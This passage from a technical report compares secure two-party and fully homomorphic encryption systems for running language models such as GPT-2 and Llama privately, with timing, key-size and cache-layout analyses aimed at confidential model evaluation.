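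The next table shows results for both systems on the same machines, which have newer GPUs than Gupta and colleagues used in their tests. Each cell gives SIGMA's figure first and FuseFSS's second.

| Model | Input tokens | Online time (s) | Key size (GB) | Key generation (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 128 | 0.064 / 0.043 | 0.350 / 0.268 | 0.07 / 0.06 |
| BERT-base | 128 | 1.61 / 1.15 | 18.08 / 13.68 | 1.32 / 1.08 |
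| BERT-large | 128 | 4.03 / 3.00 | 48.80 / 37.08 | 3.21 / 2.48 |
| GPT-2 | 128 | 1.42 / 1.07 | 15.35 / 11.92 | 1.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-Neo | 128 | 6.33 / 5.12 | 81.81 / 65.73 | 5.42 / 4.35 |
| LLaMA-7B | 16 | 6.05 / 5.57 | 71.63 / 68.95 | 4.31 / 3.93 |
| LLaMA-7B | 32 | 7.65 / 6.51 | 95.74 / 90.17 | 4.78 / 4.17 |
| LLaMA-7B | 64 | 10.92 / 8.93 | 146.10 / 134.19 | 6.38 / 5.09 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 16 | 6.52 / 6.21 | 86.78 / 83.09 | 4.57 / 4.30 |
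| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | 8.50 / 7.68 | 116.31 / 108.74 | 5.47 / 5.06 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 64 | 12.48 / 10.62 | 175.37 / 160.04 | 7.27 / 6.58 |

SIGMA's keys for GPT-2 look larger here than in the first table only because the units differ. A gigabyte is evidently 2^30 bytes both for Gupta and colleagues and in the LLaMA rows. In the BERT and GPT rows of the second table, it is a billion bytes.

The headline result for FuseFSS is that it runs BERT and GPT models 1.24 to 1.50 times faster than SIGMA, with keys 20 to 24% smaller. On LLaMA models it is only 1.05 to 1.22 times faster, with keys 4 to 9% smaller. The gains for a single activation function are much larger (keys about five to six times smaller), but FuseFSS doesn't change matrix products and makes the search for the largest score in softmax only 1.2 times faster. The threat model treats the weights as public by default, which an evaluation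 can't do, but the method also works with secret weights. The LLaMA key sizes suggest that the tests included the randomness for hiding them.

### The stock for a long answer

The LLaMA-7B rows show what the stock consists of. A curve through SIGMA's three key sizes gives, for L input tokens,

key size in GB ≈ 48.2 + 1.44 L + 0.0014 L².

Such a curve can fit any three points, so the fit alone is weak evidence. But the curve also predicts 255.4 GB for 128 tokens, almost exactly what Gupta and colleagues measured.

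The constant term matches 8 bytes for each of the 6.5 billion weights in LLaMA-7B's layers, so it is almost certainly the randomness that hides the weight matrices. The middle term covers work that every token needs, such as activations and normalization. The last term comes from softmax. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 attention heads across its 32 layers, and each head scores a new token against every token before it. Each score requires about 2.9 KB of keys.

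With a key-value cache, a decoding step should need about as many gigabytes of keys as one more token in the prefill, or roughly 1.44 + 0.0028 t for the token at position t. After a 500-token prompt, the first step would use 2.8 GB and the 2,000th would use 8.4 GB. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the measured lengths, and both teams timed only single passes.

| Stock per party for LLaMA-7B under SIGMA | Estimate |
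|---|---|
| One pass over a 500-token prompt, no further tokens | 1.1 TB |
| Same prompt, 2,000-token answer, cache, one masked copy of the weights | 12 TB |
| Same, but with new randomness for the weights at every step | 109 TB |
| Same, without a cache | about 11,600 TB |
| 8,000-token answer, cache, one masked copy of the weights | 113 TB |

The same calculation for FuseFSS gives 9.7 TB instead of 12 TB for the 2,000-token answer, a saving of about 22%. The saving is larger than in the LLaMA measurements because the randomness for the weights, which FuseFSS doesn't reduce, is a smaller share of the total in a long text.

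The parties don't know in advance when the model will stop, so they have to prepare enough randomness for the longest answer they allow. Raising the limit from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens multiplies the amount by nine. If an answer ends after 300 tokens, most of its randomness is left over. The leftover randomness would be hard to use elsewhere, because SIGMA makes each key to fit the output mask of the operation before it.

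If the stock runs out mid-answer, the parties can cut the answer short or wait for more. *CryptDough* (2026), a paper on secure data analysis, describes both stored triples and triples made on the fly, and calls the latter expensive. If a dealer is still available, the wait depends mainly on the connection. At 9.4 Gbps, delivering the keys for one token to each party would take 2.4 to 7 seconds. An evaluator testing whether a model can finish a long task would probably prefer to wait, since a truncated answer might look like a failure.

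Part of SIGMA's online time, about 4.5 seconds in the LLaMA-7B tests, doesn't depend on length. If every decoding step took that long, a 2,000-token answer would take about two and a half hours even with all the keys ready.

### Preparing matrix products for many tokens

Hou and colleagues prepare the matrix products without a dealer. They, too, take advantage of the unchanging weights.

Suppose the owner's weight is 7 and the evaluator will later want to multiply it by a secret number. All arithmetic is modulo 100. In preprocessing, the evaluator gets two random numbers, 5 and 60, and the owner gets 5 × 7 + 60 = 95 without learning 5 or 60. When the secret number turns out to be 42, the evaluator sends 42 − 5 = 37. The owner computes 37 × 7 + 95 = 354, which reduces to 54, as its share. The evaluator's share is −60, which reduces to 40. The shares add up to 94, which is 42 × 7 = 294 modulo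 100. The owner sends nothing during the online phase, and its weight never leaves its machines in any form.

Vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE) is the cryptographic tool that produces such triples of numbers. The computation and communication it needs hardly depend on how many random numbers the evaluator gets for the same weight. CipherGPT therefore combines the random numbers for all future tokens into one tall matrix and runs the most demanding step once. Averaged over 256 output tokens, multiplying a 256 × 768 matrix by a 768 × 768 weight matrix took 1.6 seconds and 8.2 MB per token. That is 2.1 times faster than Iron, an earlier two-party system, with 3.8 times less traffic. Over 1,024 tokens, CipherGPT was 2.5 times faster than Iron, with 11.2 times less traffic.

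Hou and colleagues tested this without a key-value cache, so every token brought 256 new rows. They estimate that the method reduces the number of encrypted multiplications by a factor of t × n / 144, for t tokens with n rows each. That factor is 455 for 256 tokens without a cache, but only about 14 for 2,000 tokens with a cache, because each token then adds only one row.

The savings also apply to only a small part of the total. CipherGPT still needed 24 minutes on a single processor thread and 93 GB of traffic to generate one token with GPT-2, and matrix products made up only 2.6% of that traffic. Hou and colleagues consider this impractical for chat but suggest that it could be tolerable when an institution uses secret prompts to score a model for its owner.

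### Who supplies the randomness

A dealer knows every mask. If it saw the messages between the parties, or worked with one of them, it could subtract the masks and read both the prompts and the weights. So neither the evaluator nor the owner can be the dealer.

SIGMA and FuseFSS assume an outside dealer, and the figures in the tables above depend on that assumption. Two companies might use an auditor as the dealer. For two rival states, the obvious candidate is a third state, which would deliver the same gigabytes in the same time but might want the weights itself and may be able to tap the connection. The parties can encrypt their messages to each other so that the dealer never sees the masked values, and they can open a random sample of the triples to check that the dealer made them correctly. But they can't detect a dealer that secretly gives its records to the other side.

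Alternatively, the two parties can generate the randomness themselves. *ORQ* (2025) describes how they can build a Beaver triple. Each party picks its own shares of a and b, and only the two cross terms, in which one party's share of a is multiplied by the other's share of b, need cryptography. A common tool for this is oblivious transfer, in which one party offers two messages and the other receives the one it chooses. The sender doesn't learn which one the receiver chose, and the receiver learns nothing about the other message.

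Generating triples through oblivious transfer takes considerably more traffic than getting them from a dealer. *FESC* (2026), a paper on secure inference with a state-space model (a language model without attention scores), estimates about 33 bytes per triple from a dealer and 300 bytes through oblivious transfer. For 2,048 tokens, the totals are 14.7 GB with a dealer and 133.9 GB without one.

Pseudorandom correlation generators reduce the traffic by exchanging short seeds, which each party expands on its own machine. CipherGPT's VOLE works this way. In the generator that *Interflow* (2026) describes, the parties grow trees whose leaves become oblivious transfers, communicating only a little for each level. A variant called a pseudorandom correlation function would let the parties derive new triples whenever they need them, so they could not run out of triples during a long answer. *Client-Aided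 Secure Two-Party Computation of Dynamic Controllers* (2025) proposes this for industrial control, with a client that hands out the keys, but leaves efficient constructions to future work. In an evaluation, the client would also be one of the two parties, so both parties would have to generate the keys jointly.

Triples are only part of the problem, because SIGMA and FuseFSS mostly need comparison keys. Generating one for 64-bit numbers takes 224 AES encryptions by Gupta and colleagues' formula. A dealer computes these in plaintext, at full speed. Without a dealer, the parties would have to generate the keys under secure computation or with a specialised protocol, and neither paper measures the overhead of doing so.

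## Reusing attention state between tokens in hybrid protocols

For a 2,000-token answer, the estimates for PUMA and SIGMA were roughly a thousand times higher without a key-value cache than with one, because without one the parties have to run the whole text through every layer again for each new token. The gap widens as the answer gets longer.

### How the work grows

Let m be the number of prompt tokens and T the number of output tokens. Without a cache, the pass that produces output token i processes m + i − 1 tokens, so the whole answer takes

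Tm + T(T − 1)/2

token vectors. With a cache, the prefill processes m tokens and each later step processes one, for a total of m + T − 1. For the earlier example of a 500-token prompt and a 2,000-token answer, that is three million vectors against 2,500. For a 4,000-token answer, the first number more than triples and the second doesn't quite double.

The difference is even larger for attention scores. Each head computes L² scores in a full pass over L tokens, but only the newest row of L scores in a cached step. In the same example, each head computes about 5.2 billion scores without a cache and 3.25 million with one. Even with a cache, the total number of scores grows roughly with the square of the answer's length, because each step attends to more text than the last. Claims of linear scaling with a cache usually refer to the time for one step.

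In a protocol that works only on secret shares, such as PUMA, storing the cache is easy because each party can keep its own shares of the keys and values. Storage is harder in hybrid protocols because the matrix products output the keys and values as ciphertexts. The model owner can store these ciphertexts without being able to read them, but it can use them efficiently only if the encrypted numbers are in the right order.

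### Thousands of slots for one token

A ciphertext in these systems has 8,192 slots, each of which holds one number. The owner can add or multiply two ciphertexts slot by slot, which handles all 8,192 pairs at once. To combine numbers in different slots, it has to rotate the ciphertext, which shifts every number by the same number of slots. Rotations are slow, so the layout of a matrix largely determines how long a matrix product takes.

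For whole texts, *BOLT*, by Pang, Zhu and colleagues, packs the columns of the input matrix X next to each other. Each column holds the same feature for every token. In a model with 768 features, such as BERT-base or GPT-2 Base, a 128-token text has 98,304 numbers, which fill exactly 12 ciphertexts. Each column of the product XW is a weighted sum of the columns of X, so most of the work is multiplying full ciphertexts by weights and adding the results. For the query matrix of one attention head, BOLT needs 768 multiplications and 43 rotations. Gazelle, an earlier hybrid system designed for image models, would need 98,304 multiplications and 96,768 rotations.

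Each decoding step adds only one new token. In BOLT's layout, the token's 768 numbers are in different columns and so are spread across all 12 ciphertexts, with 64 in each. More than 99% of the slots hold padding, but the owner still has to do all 768 multiplications and 43 rotations. The owner can instead fill the empty slots by reprocessing old tokens, but a cache is meant to avoid that repetition.

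Systems based entirely on FHE also need a special design for this, and *Cachemir*, by contrast with BOLT, *Cachemir* (2026) offers one.

### A decoding step in CryptoGen

CryptoGen, by Zhang and colleagues, changes the layout between prefill and decoding.

CryptoGen uses BOLT's column layout for the prefill. The owner computes the queries, keys and values for the whole prompt and stores the encrypted keys and values in columns.

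For decoding, the protocol packs all 768 numbers of the new token into a single ciphertext, and the owner arranges its weights along the diagonals of the matrix. Suppose the token's vector is (3, 5) and the weight matrix has rows (1, 2) and (4, 6), so the product is (23, 36). The owner multiplies the vector slot by slot by the main diagonal, (1, 6), which gives (3, 30). It then rotates the vector to (5, 3) and multiplies it by the other diagonal, (4, 2), which gives (20, 6). Adding the two results gives (23, 36). Computing the query for one GPT-2 head this way takes 64 multiplications and 5 rotations per token. The paper's formula, which leaves out constant factors, suggests that multiplications should fall 128-fold for a 128-token prompt, but the reduction in the paper's own count is 12-fold.

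The cache now has two parts with different layouts. Keys from the prompt are in columns, and keys from generated tokens are in rows, with the 64 numbers of each key side by side. The owner computes the scores for the two parts in different ways:

- For the prompt, it isolates each number of the query, copies it into every slot, and multiplies it by the matching column of keys. Adding up the 64 results gives the scores for all prompt tokens at once.
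- For generated tokens, it multiplies the query by a key slot by slot and adds up the products by folding. To add up (2, 5, 1, 4), for example, it rotates the list by two places and adds it to the original, which gives (3, 9, 3, 9). Another rotation by one place and another addition put the total, 12, in every slot. A key with 64 numbers needs six rotations instead of 63.

After the softmax, the owner multiplies the attention weights by the cached values. In this step it swaps the two methods, folding the products for the prompt and copying individual attention weights for the generated tokens.

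The owner then adds the new key and value to the cache. Each has only 64 numbers per head, so storing it in its own ciphertext would waste over 99% of the slots. CryptoGen multiplies the new key by a mask of zeros and ones, which leaves it in the next free block of 64 slots, and adds the result to the existing cache ciphertext. One ciphertext holds 128 keys, and then the owner must start another.

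With the paper's encryption settings, a ciphertext takes about 0.45 MB. If every head in GPT-2 Base stored each key and value in its own ciphertext, a 2,000-token answer would need around 260 GB, about twice the memory of the test machine. Packing 128 of them into each ciphertext reduces this to about 2 GB.

Each homomorphic operation also adds noise to a ciphertext, and too much noise makes it impossible to decrypt. New keys and values are already noisy when they reach the cache. When the noise budget is nearly used up, the owner subtracts a random mask r from the cache and sends the result to the evaluator. The evaluator decrypts it, sees only masked numbers, encrypts them afresh and sends them back, and the owner adds r again. This takes one exchange and replaces bootstrapping, but the evaluator has to stay online. Zhang and colleagues measured the overhead at less than 1% for texts of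 up to 512 tokens. The overhead is low because attention creates new ciphertexts and leaves the stored ones unchanged, so the cache only gets noisier when the owner adds new keys and values to it.

The noise in a returned ciphertext can also reveal something about the weights. BOLT therefore adds a large amount of noise before the owner sends anything back. CryptoGen's refresh procedure doesn't list this step, though a model owner would probably want it.

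As in other hybrid protocols, the parties switch to secret shares for the nonlinear layers. The encrypted numbers and the shares use different moduli, so Pang and colleagues add a conversion that takes 2 to 9% of BOLT's running time. CryptoGen reuses BOLT's softmax, which splits each exponent into a multiple of ln 2 and a small remainder. For e^−3, the parties write −3 as −4 × 0.693 − 0.227. They approximate e^−0.227 as 0.798 with a quadratic polynomial, then halve it four times to get 0.0499. The true value is 0.0498. Halving takes little work because it only shifts the bits of a number.

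### The test against BOLT

Zhang and colleagues tested CryptoGen on GPT-2 Base with a 64-token prompt and text lengths from 64 to 512 tokens, using one workstation with a 16-core processor. They report that the model predicted text almost as well as it did without encryption.

Their baseline is BOLT, which they adapted because it doesn't generate text. They fill the input with placeholders up to the desired length, then replace one placeholder with each new token and rerun the model on the whole input. The table gives the time in seconds for one transformer block, and GPT-2 Base has 12 blocks.

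| Text length | Linear layers, CryptoGen / BOLT | Attention products, CryptoGen / BOLT | Nonlinear layers, CryptoGen / BOLT | Total, CryptoGen / BOLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.90 / 4.75 | 0.62 / 5.27 | 2.08 / 1.90 | 9.60 / 11.92 |
| 128 | 6.96 / 8.86 | 7.31 / 15.89 | 2.18 / 3.67 | 16.45 / 28.42 |
| 256 | 7.16 / 21.51 | 24.57 / 52.95 | 2.11 / 6.59 | 33.84 / 81.05 |
| 512 | 6.56 / 44.52 | 56.68 / 172.70 | 2.31 / 8.48 | 65.55 / 225.70 |

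These are almost certainly times for one decoding step. CryptoGen's linear layers do the same work for every new token, so their time over a whole run would grow with the number of tokens, but it stays at about 7 seconds. The BOLT figures also support this. In Pang and colleagues' own test, a full pass over 128 tokens with BERT-base, which has the same number of blocks and features, took 185 seconds, or about 15 seconds per block. They used two larger machines, so 28 seconds on a 16-core workstation is reasonable for one pass but far too short for dozens.

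Multiplying by 12 gives about 115 seconds per token for CryptoGen at length 64 and 787 seconds, or 13 minutes, at length 512. BOLT would take 143 seconds at length 64 and 45 minutes at length 512. These totals leave out the final product that gives the logits and the step that chooses the next token.

### Why attention slows down so quickly

Zhang and colleagues describe CryptoGen's attention time as growing in proportion to length, but from 64 to 256 tokens the length grows fourfold and the attention time about fortyfold. This is mostly because each generated token adds about 13 times as much time as a prompt token. At length 64, the cache holds only prompt tokens, while at lengths 128, 256 and 512 it also holds 64, 192 and 448 generated ones. Attention time therefore grows linearly with the number of generated tokens, not with total length. A fixed 0.6 seconds or so plus 0.125 seconds per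 generated token fits all four measurements fairly well.

This is expected from the design for the values, since the owner has to copy each generated token's attention weight separately, but it is surprising for the scores. The two attention products take almost the same time at every length. If 128 keys share a ciphertext, however, one multiplication should cover them all, and the time for the scores should barely rise until the ciphertext is full.

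Zhang and colleagues state that attention takes longer at each step as the cache grows. The attention figures would also fit a constant time per step if they were totals over the run, in which case a step at length 512 would take far less than 65 seconds per block. But that reading would contradict their statement, and it would mean that the table mixes totals with single steps.

If the table does show single steps, generating a long answer is still impractical. Extending the straight line to 2,000 output tokens after a 64-token prompt gives about 37 days for GPT-2 Base, and attention to generated tokens accounts for over 90% of that time. If attention stayed as fast as at length 64, the same answer would take under three days.

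### How much faster than BOLT

The abstract claims 4.4 to 7.6 times lower latency per token than earlier systems for lengths of 128 to 512 tokens. The per-block totals give speedups of 1.7 times at 128 tokens, 2.4 times at 256 and 3.4 times at 512. Zhang and colleagues quote both the 7.6 and 3.4 figures without explaining the difference.

Part of it may come from the placeholders, which pad BOLT's input to the final length. BOLT's first step therefore takes as long as its last, while CryptoGen's early steps are much faster than its late ones. Averaged over a whole run, the straight-line estimate gives speedups of 2.1, 3.8 and 6.0. This comes closer to the claim at 512 tokens but doesn't account for it. A baseline that processed only the tokens generated so far would be faster.

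BOLT is also a fairly weak baseline for long texts. *CipherPrune* (2025), which shares an author with CryptoGen, describes BOLT as the state of the art but notes that it has trouble with long inputs. *Accelerating Private Large Transformers Inference through Fine-grained Collaborative Computation* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a system without a cache that took 54 to 64% less running time than BOLT. If that reduction carried over to this test, the system would take 10 to 13 seconds per block at 128 tokens, faster than CryptoGen's 16, but 81 to 104 seconds at 512 tokens, slower than CryptoGen. The advantage of a cache should keep growing beyond that length, since a pass without one computes a full table of scores.

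At length 64, CryptoGen takes longer on linear layers, GELU and normalization for one token than BOLT takes for all 64. Part of the nonlinear layers' running time doesn't shrink with the input, and much of that part is probably communication rounds. BOLT needs 10,509 rounds and 59.6 GB for a pass over 128 tokens. A cached step should send far less data, since GELU handles 3,072 numbers per block instead of 393,216, but with BOLT's nonlinear protocols it probably still needs close to 10,000 rounds. Zhang and colleagues ran their test on one workstation and don't report network speed, delay or traffic, so their timings may include almost none of the waiting that two separate facilities would face.

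## Generating text under fully homomorphic encryption

Unlike CryptoGen and other hybrid protocols, FHE lets the model owner compute the whole decoding step alone. The evaluator encrypts the newest token's vector and sends it to the owner. The owner runs every layer on ciphertexts, using its unencrypted weights, and returns encrypted logits. The evaluator decrypts them, picks the next token and encrypts its vector for the next step. The two sides therefore communicate once per token, while a full pass with BOLT takes about 10,000 rounds.

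The traffic is small too. With the encryption settings in *Cachemir*, a fresh ciphertext is about 10 MB, and the logits for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens fit into four ciphertexts of roughly 1 MB each. A 2,000-token answer would need less than 30 GB, while CrypTen sent 702 GB for a single pass. At the start, the evaluator also has to send a one-time set of public keys, each tens of megabytes, so that the owner can multiply and rotate ciphertexts.

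In exchange, the owner has to do far more computation, and much of it only serves to keep the ciphertexts usable.

### Levels and bootstrapping

The systems in this section all build on CKKS, an encryption scheme for approximate arithmetic with real numbers. Like PUMA, CKKS stores fractions as scaled-up whole numbers and removes the extra factor after each multiplication. With a scale of 100, for example, 1.5 × 2.2 becomes 150 × 220 = 33,000, and dividing by 100 gives 330, which represents 3.30. The division also shrinks the ciphertext's modulus, which limits how large a number the ciphertext can hold. A modulus of 10^9 falls to 10^7, then 10^5, then 10^3 over three multiplications. The 330 still fits, but another product wouldn't. A ciphertext's levels are the number of multiplications it has left, so this one started with three and now has none.

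Cachemir's ciphertexts have 13 usable levels. Additions use none, and multiplications done in parallel use only one between them, so the number of levels a computation needs depends only on its longest chain of multiplications. Cachemir's softmax needs a chain of 43. A larger starting modulus would provide more levels, but for a given ciphertext size it would also weaken the encryption.

Bootstrapping restores the levels. The owner takes the used-up ciphertext and treats it as if it had a large modulus again. This changes the hidden number from 330 to 330 plus some unknown multiple of 1,000, such as 4,330. To get 330 back, the owner has to compute the remainder after division by 1,000 without seeing the number, using only additions and multiplications. It does this with a polynomial that approximates a sine wave, because a sine repeats at regular intervals as the remainder does. In Cachemir's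 settings, bootstrapping uses 15 levels and leaves 13 for the model.

On an A100 GPU, a bootstrap to level 13 takes 126 milliseconds, about as long as 200 rotations at that level. Other operations take longer at high levels because the numbers are larger. A rotation takes 0.16 milliseconds at level 1 and 0.61 at level 13. A fast system should therefore use few bootstraps and run its heavy matrix products at low levels.

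### Packing eight copies of one token

The CKKS ciphertexts in Cachemir have 32,768 slots, four times as many as CryptoGen's. Llama-3-8B represents each token as 4,096 numbers, so a single token would leave seven eighths of the ciphertext empty. Cachemir fills the empty slots with shifted copies of the same token, which lets one multiplication handle eight diagonals of the weight matrix.

In the previous section's example, the token's vector was (3, 5), the weight matrix had rows (1, 2) and (4, 6), and CryptoGen needed two multiplications to get (23, 36). Cachemir needs only one. Suppose the ciphertext has four slots. Cachemir leaves gaps between the numbers, so the ciphertext holds (3, 0, 5, 0). The owner rotates it by one place to get (0, 5, 0, 3) and adds the two, which gives (3, 5, 5, 3). It interleaves the two diagonals of the matrix, (1, 6) and (4, 2), as (1, 4, 6, 2). Multiplying the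 two slot by slot gives (3, 20, 30, 6). Rotating this by one place and adding again gives (23, 50, 36, 9), with the answer in slots one and three.

The 50 and the 9 are leftover values, which the owner has to clear by multiplying by a mask of zeros and ones. A separate multiplication for this would use a level after every matrix product. Cachemir avoids this by building the mask into a multiplication that is needed anyway, such as the one that encodes the token's position. This halves the levels that the matrix products in a block use, from ten to five.

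To multiply by a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, Cachemir uses 512 multiplications and 52 rotations. BOLT's method, padded to fill these larger ciphertexts, uses 4,096 multiplications and 375 rotations. On a CPU at level 4, the product takes 1.33 seconds with Cachemir and 15.8 seconds with BOLT's method.

### The encrypted cache

The key cache uses the gaps in the same way. One ciphertext holds the interleaved keys of eight tokens. When a new token arrives, the owner shifts its key into the next free position and adds it to the ciphertext. To compute attention scores, the owner fills a ciphertext with copies of the query and multiplies it by each key ciphertext, which gives the scores for eight tokens in all 32 heads at once. It then collects the scores for up to 1,024 tokens in one ciphertext, so the softmax takes the same amount of work for 20 tokens as for 1,000.

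The values have a different layout, because the owner has to multiply them by the softmax output and get a vector with the gaps the next matrix product needs. Each token's values are spread over 128 ciphertexts, and adding a token requires a masked addition to each, which takes little computation.

For 1,024 tokens, the cache therefore takes 256 ciphertexts per block, or 8,192 for the 32 blocks of Llama-3-8B. *Cachemir* reports a total size of about 17 GB, or roughly 2 MB per ciphertext. A 500-token prompt with a 2,000-token answer would need a little over 40 GB.

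With this cache, attention takes a small part of the time. The two attention products take 0.13 seconds per block for a 512-token text. In CryptoGen, these products took 57 of 66 seconds at that length, on a much smaller model and without a GPU.

### Where to put the bootstraps

The owner can bootstrap a ciphertext early, when it still has levels left, or late, and the timing affects how fast the following layers run. Cachemir treats this choice as a shortest-path problem. Each point is a possible input level for a layer, and the distance between two points is the time to run the layer plus a bootstrap if one is needed. The shortest path gives the fastest schedule.

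The map stays small because bootstrapping never helps before the levels have run out, and because all 32 blocks have the same structure, so one block's schedule can be reused for the rest. Cachemir also allows bootstraps inside nonlinear layers, which earlier planners for image models did not allow.

The benefit for text generation is modest. *Cachemir* claims in its introduction a 1.98-fold reduction in bootstrapping latency, but this figure comes from the running time of the planner itself, which takes 234 milliseconds instead of 463. The better schedule speeds up a block by a factor of 1.10 on a CPU. Total bootstrapping time stays at 360 seconds, and the gain comes from running other layers at lower levels. Computing the queries, keys and values, for instance, takes 4 seconds instead of 13.

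### How long a token takes

On one A100, Cachemir takes 3.02 seconds per block for Llama-3-8B, or 1.61 minutes per token for all 32 blocks. Bootstrapping takes 1.78 seconds of each block, or 14 to 21 bootstraps. These results are sums of separate module timings, and no complete answer was timed.

The 3.02 seconds also include 0.38 seconds for the prefill, spread over the generated tokens. The test assumes a 64-token prompt in a 512-token text. In the CPU breakdown, the prefill entry is exactly 64/512 of the other entries combined, so the team seems to have counted each prompt token as one full decoding step. Without the prefill share, a step takes about 84 seconds. If each prompt token takes a full step, the first token after a 500-token prompt would arrive after almost 12 hours, and a 2,000-token answer would be complete 59 hours after the start.

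Even this may be optimistic, because the breakdown has no entry for moving weights to the GPU. Encoded for CKKS, the model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, but the A100 has 80 GB of memory. At 25 GB per second, moving 300 GB would add 12 seconds to every token.

*Cachemir* also reports running 49 times faster than MOAI and 67 times faster than THOR, two earlier FHE systems, on a CPU. The paper estimates the baseline times from operation counts and the average time per operation. Neither baseline has a cache, and adding one alone accounts for factors of 28 and 39, respectively.

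*ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding et al., 2026) reimplemented Cachemir as a baseline for a newer system. Three of Cachemir's researchers also worked on *ROSETTA*. For Llama-3-8B on a CPU, *ROSETTA* reports 4.25 hours per token, which matches the original paper. On an A100, it reports 8.16 minutes per token instead of 1.61, even though the rerun leaves out the prefill. The longer time is the safer one for planning an evaluation until someone has generated a whole answer. The rerun confirms that the length of the text has little effect on the time per token. Going from 512 tokens to about 8,000 raises it by only 20%, to 9.77 minutes.

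ROSETTA speeds up the nonlinear layers by using two encryption schemes. FHE systems usually compute softmax by shrinking the scores, taking exponentials, squaring them and normalizing, which avoids the search for the largest score that PUMA needs first. For scores of 2 and 0, halving gives 1 and 0, the exponentials are 2.718 and 1, and their squares are 7.389 and 1. Dividing by the sum gives 0.881 and 0.119, the correct softmax. The exponentials suit CKKS because one ciphertext holds those for every cached token. The division needs only one reciprocal per head, but computing it precisely in CKKS takes many multiplications in a row.

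Yu and colleagues compute the softmax's reciprocal in TFHE, a scheme that encrypts one number at a time. Its bootstrapping can evaluate any function by table lookup while it refreshes the ciphertext. A softmax over 1,024 scores takes 44.1 seconds entirely in CKKS, 57.9 seconds entirely in TFHE and 22.2 seconds combining the two. A single table has only 2,048 entries, which is too coarse, so they split the range into four segments and interpolate within each.

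With ROSETTA, Llama-3-8B takes 5.18 minutes per token on one A100 at a length of 512 tokens, and 5.41 minutes at 2,000. At these speeds, a 2,000-token answer would take more than a week.

### Encrypting only the end of the prompt

*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* reports faster generation with a CKKS implementation of Llama-2-7B for prompts that are mostly public. It accepts 4,096 input tokens, but only the last 128 are encrypted. On eight consumer RTX 4090 GPUs, the prefill takes 85 seconds and each further token takes 33 seconds.

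The prefill has two stages:

- In the public prefill, the owner reads the first 3,968 tokens in the clear and runs the model on them as usual. This takes very little time and produces an ordinary, unencrypted key-value cache.
- In the private prefill, the owner processes the 128 encrypted tokens, which attend to the public cache and to each other, and produces the first output token.

Each token depends only on earlier ones, so if the public part comes first, it can't depend on the secret part. Only attention scores that involve a secret token need encryption, and these fill 128 of the table's 4,096 rows, or about 3%.

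Most of these encrypted scores come from multiplying an encrypted query by an unencrypted key, which is much faster than multiplying two ciphertexts. Even so, there are so many scores that bootstrapping them all would take too long. The team therefore designed a softmax that uses only eight levels for the scores. The only long chain of multiplications computes the normalizing factor, and it runs in a small separate computation with its own bootstraps.

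The team also reduces extreme values inside the model, since a polynomial that covers a wider range needs more multiplications. Like Zhao and Fang in SOAL, they put a few fixed tokens in front of the prompt. This lowers the largest input to the normalization from 2,244 to 7.65. They also rotate the model's internal coordinates, which spreads large values over many dimensions without changing the output.

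An evaluator could use the public part for a long manual, a code base or general instructions and keep the question secret. But the public part may reveal what the test is about. Everything after the first secret word also has to be encrypted, including the model's answer. The figure of 33 seconds per token applies to a cache with few encrypted entries. After 2,000 output tokens, the cache would hold more than 2,000 encrypted entries, and later steps may take longer. Even at a constant 33 seconds per token, the answer would take about 18 hours.

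Both times come from multiplying the second block's time by 32, and neither includes choosing the next token. The second block also ran on four GPUs, where a decoding step takes only 15% longer. An evaluator with many prompts could produce about 1.7 times as much text in the same time by running two prompts at once on four GPUs each.

### Other GPU results

NEXUS was the first non-interactive system for transformers based entirely on FHE. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* lists its running time along with those of MOAI and THOR. NEXUS and MOAI both have running times for Llama-3-8B, but Yu and colleagues found that the softmax in these two systems breaks down on the wide range of scores in models of this size, so those times are for a computation that wouldn't produce usable text.

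Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) built Cerium, the system behind the 134-second run of Llama-3-8B mentioned earlier. It was the first GPU system to bootstrap in under 10 milliseconds, taking 7.5 milliseconds. They report that it matches the performance of CraterLake, a design for a dedicated FHE chip. That comparison is the closest these results come to a hardware accelerator, but it doesn't include a token rate, and CraterLake's published performance comes from simulation.

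*Terrazzo* (Shokri and Tsoutsos, 2026) uses a newer scheme called GL that can multiply encrypted matrices directly. GL's ciphertexts and keys are so large that a straightforward implementation would need terabytes of GPU memory even for small language models, so Terrazzo splits the work into tiles that fit on a consumer GPU. It averages 7.04 seconds per input on BERT-base, but only in batches of 256, which take half an hour each. BERT-base doesn't generate text, so the result is more relevant to an evaluator who wants to classify several hundred documents.

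| System | Model | GPUs | Input | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEXUS | Llama-3-8B | 4 A100 | 8 tokens | 51.84 s per token, amortized |
| MOAI | Llama-3-8B | 1 A100 | 8 tokens | 224.53 s for one pass |
| THOR | BERT-base | 1 A100 | 128 tokens | 602 s for one pass |
| Cerium | Llama-3-8B | 8 H100 | 128 tokens | 295 s for one pass |
| Cerium | Llama-3-8B | 8 B200 | 128 tokens | 134 s for one pass |
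| Terrazzo | BERT-base | 1 A100 | 256 inputs | 29.98 s per input, amortized |
| Terrazzo | BERT-base | 1 RTX 5090 | 256 inputs | 7.04 s per input, amortized |
| Cachemir, own figure | Llama-3-8B | 1 A100 | 512-token text | 97 s per output token |
| Cachemir, rerun by Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 A100 | 512-token text | 490 s per output token |
| ROSETTA | Llama-3-8B | 1 A100 | 512-token text | 311 s per output token |
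| *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090 | 4,096 tokens, 128 encrypted | 33 s per output token |

### Generating text without the evaluator

In all of these systems, the evaluator has to stay online to choose each token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) removes this requirement. In its system, AR-HE, the owner picks the token under encryption, looks up its vector and adds the vector to the encrypted text without learning which token it was. The evaluator sends one encrypted prompt and later receives the encrypted answer.

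They ran GPT-2 small, the 12-block model that earlier sections call GPT-2 Base, on one H100. Each generated token takes 544 seconds, compared with 4,715 seconds without their optimizations. The prefill for a 32-token prompt takes 4,630 seconds. They used random weights, which doesn't affect the timing because the sequence of operations is the same for any weights.

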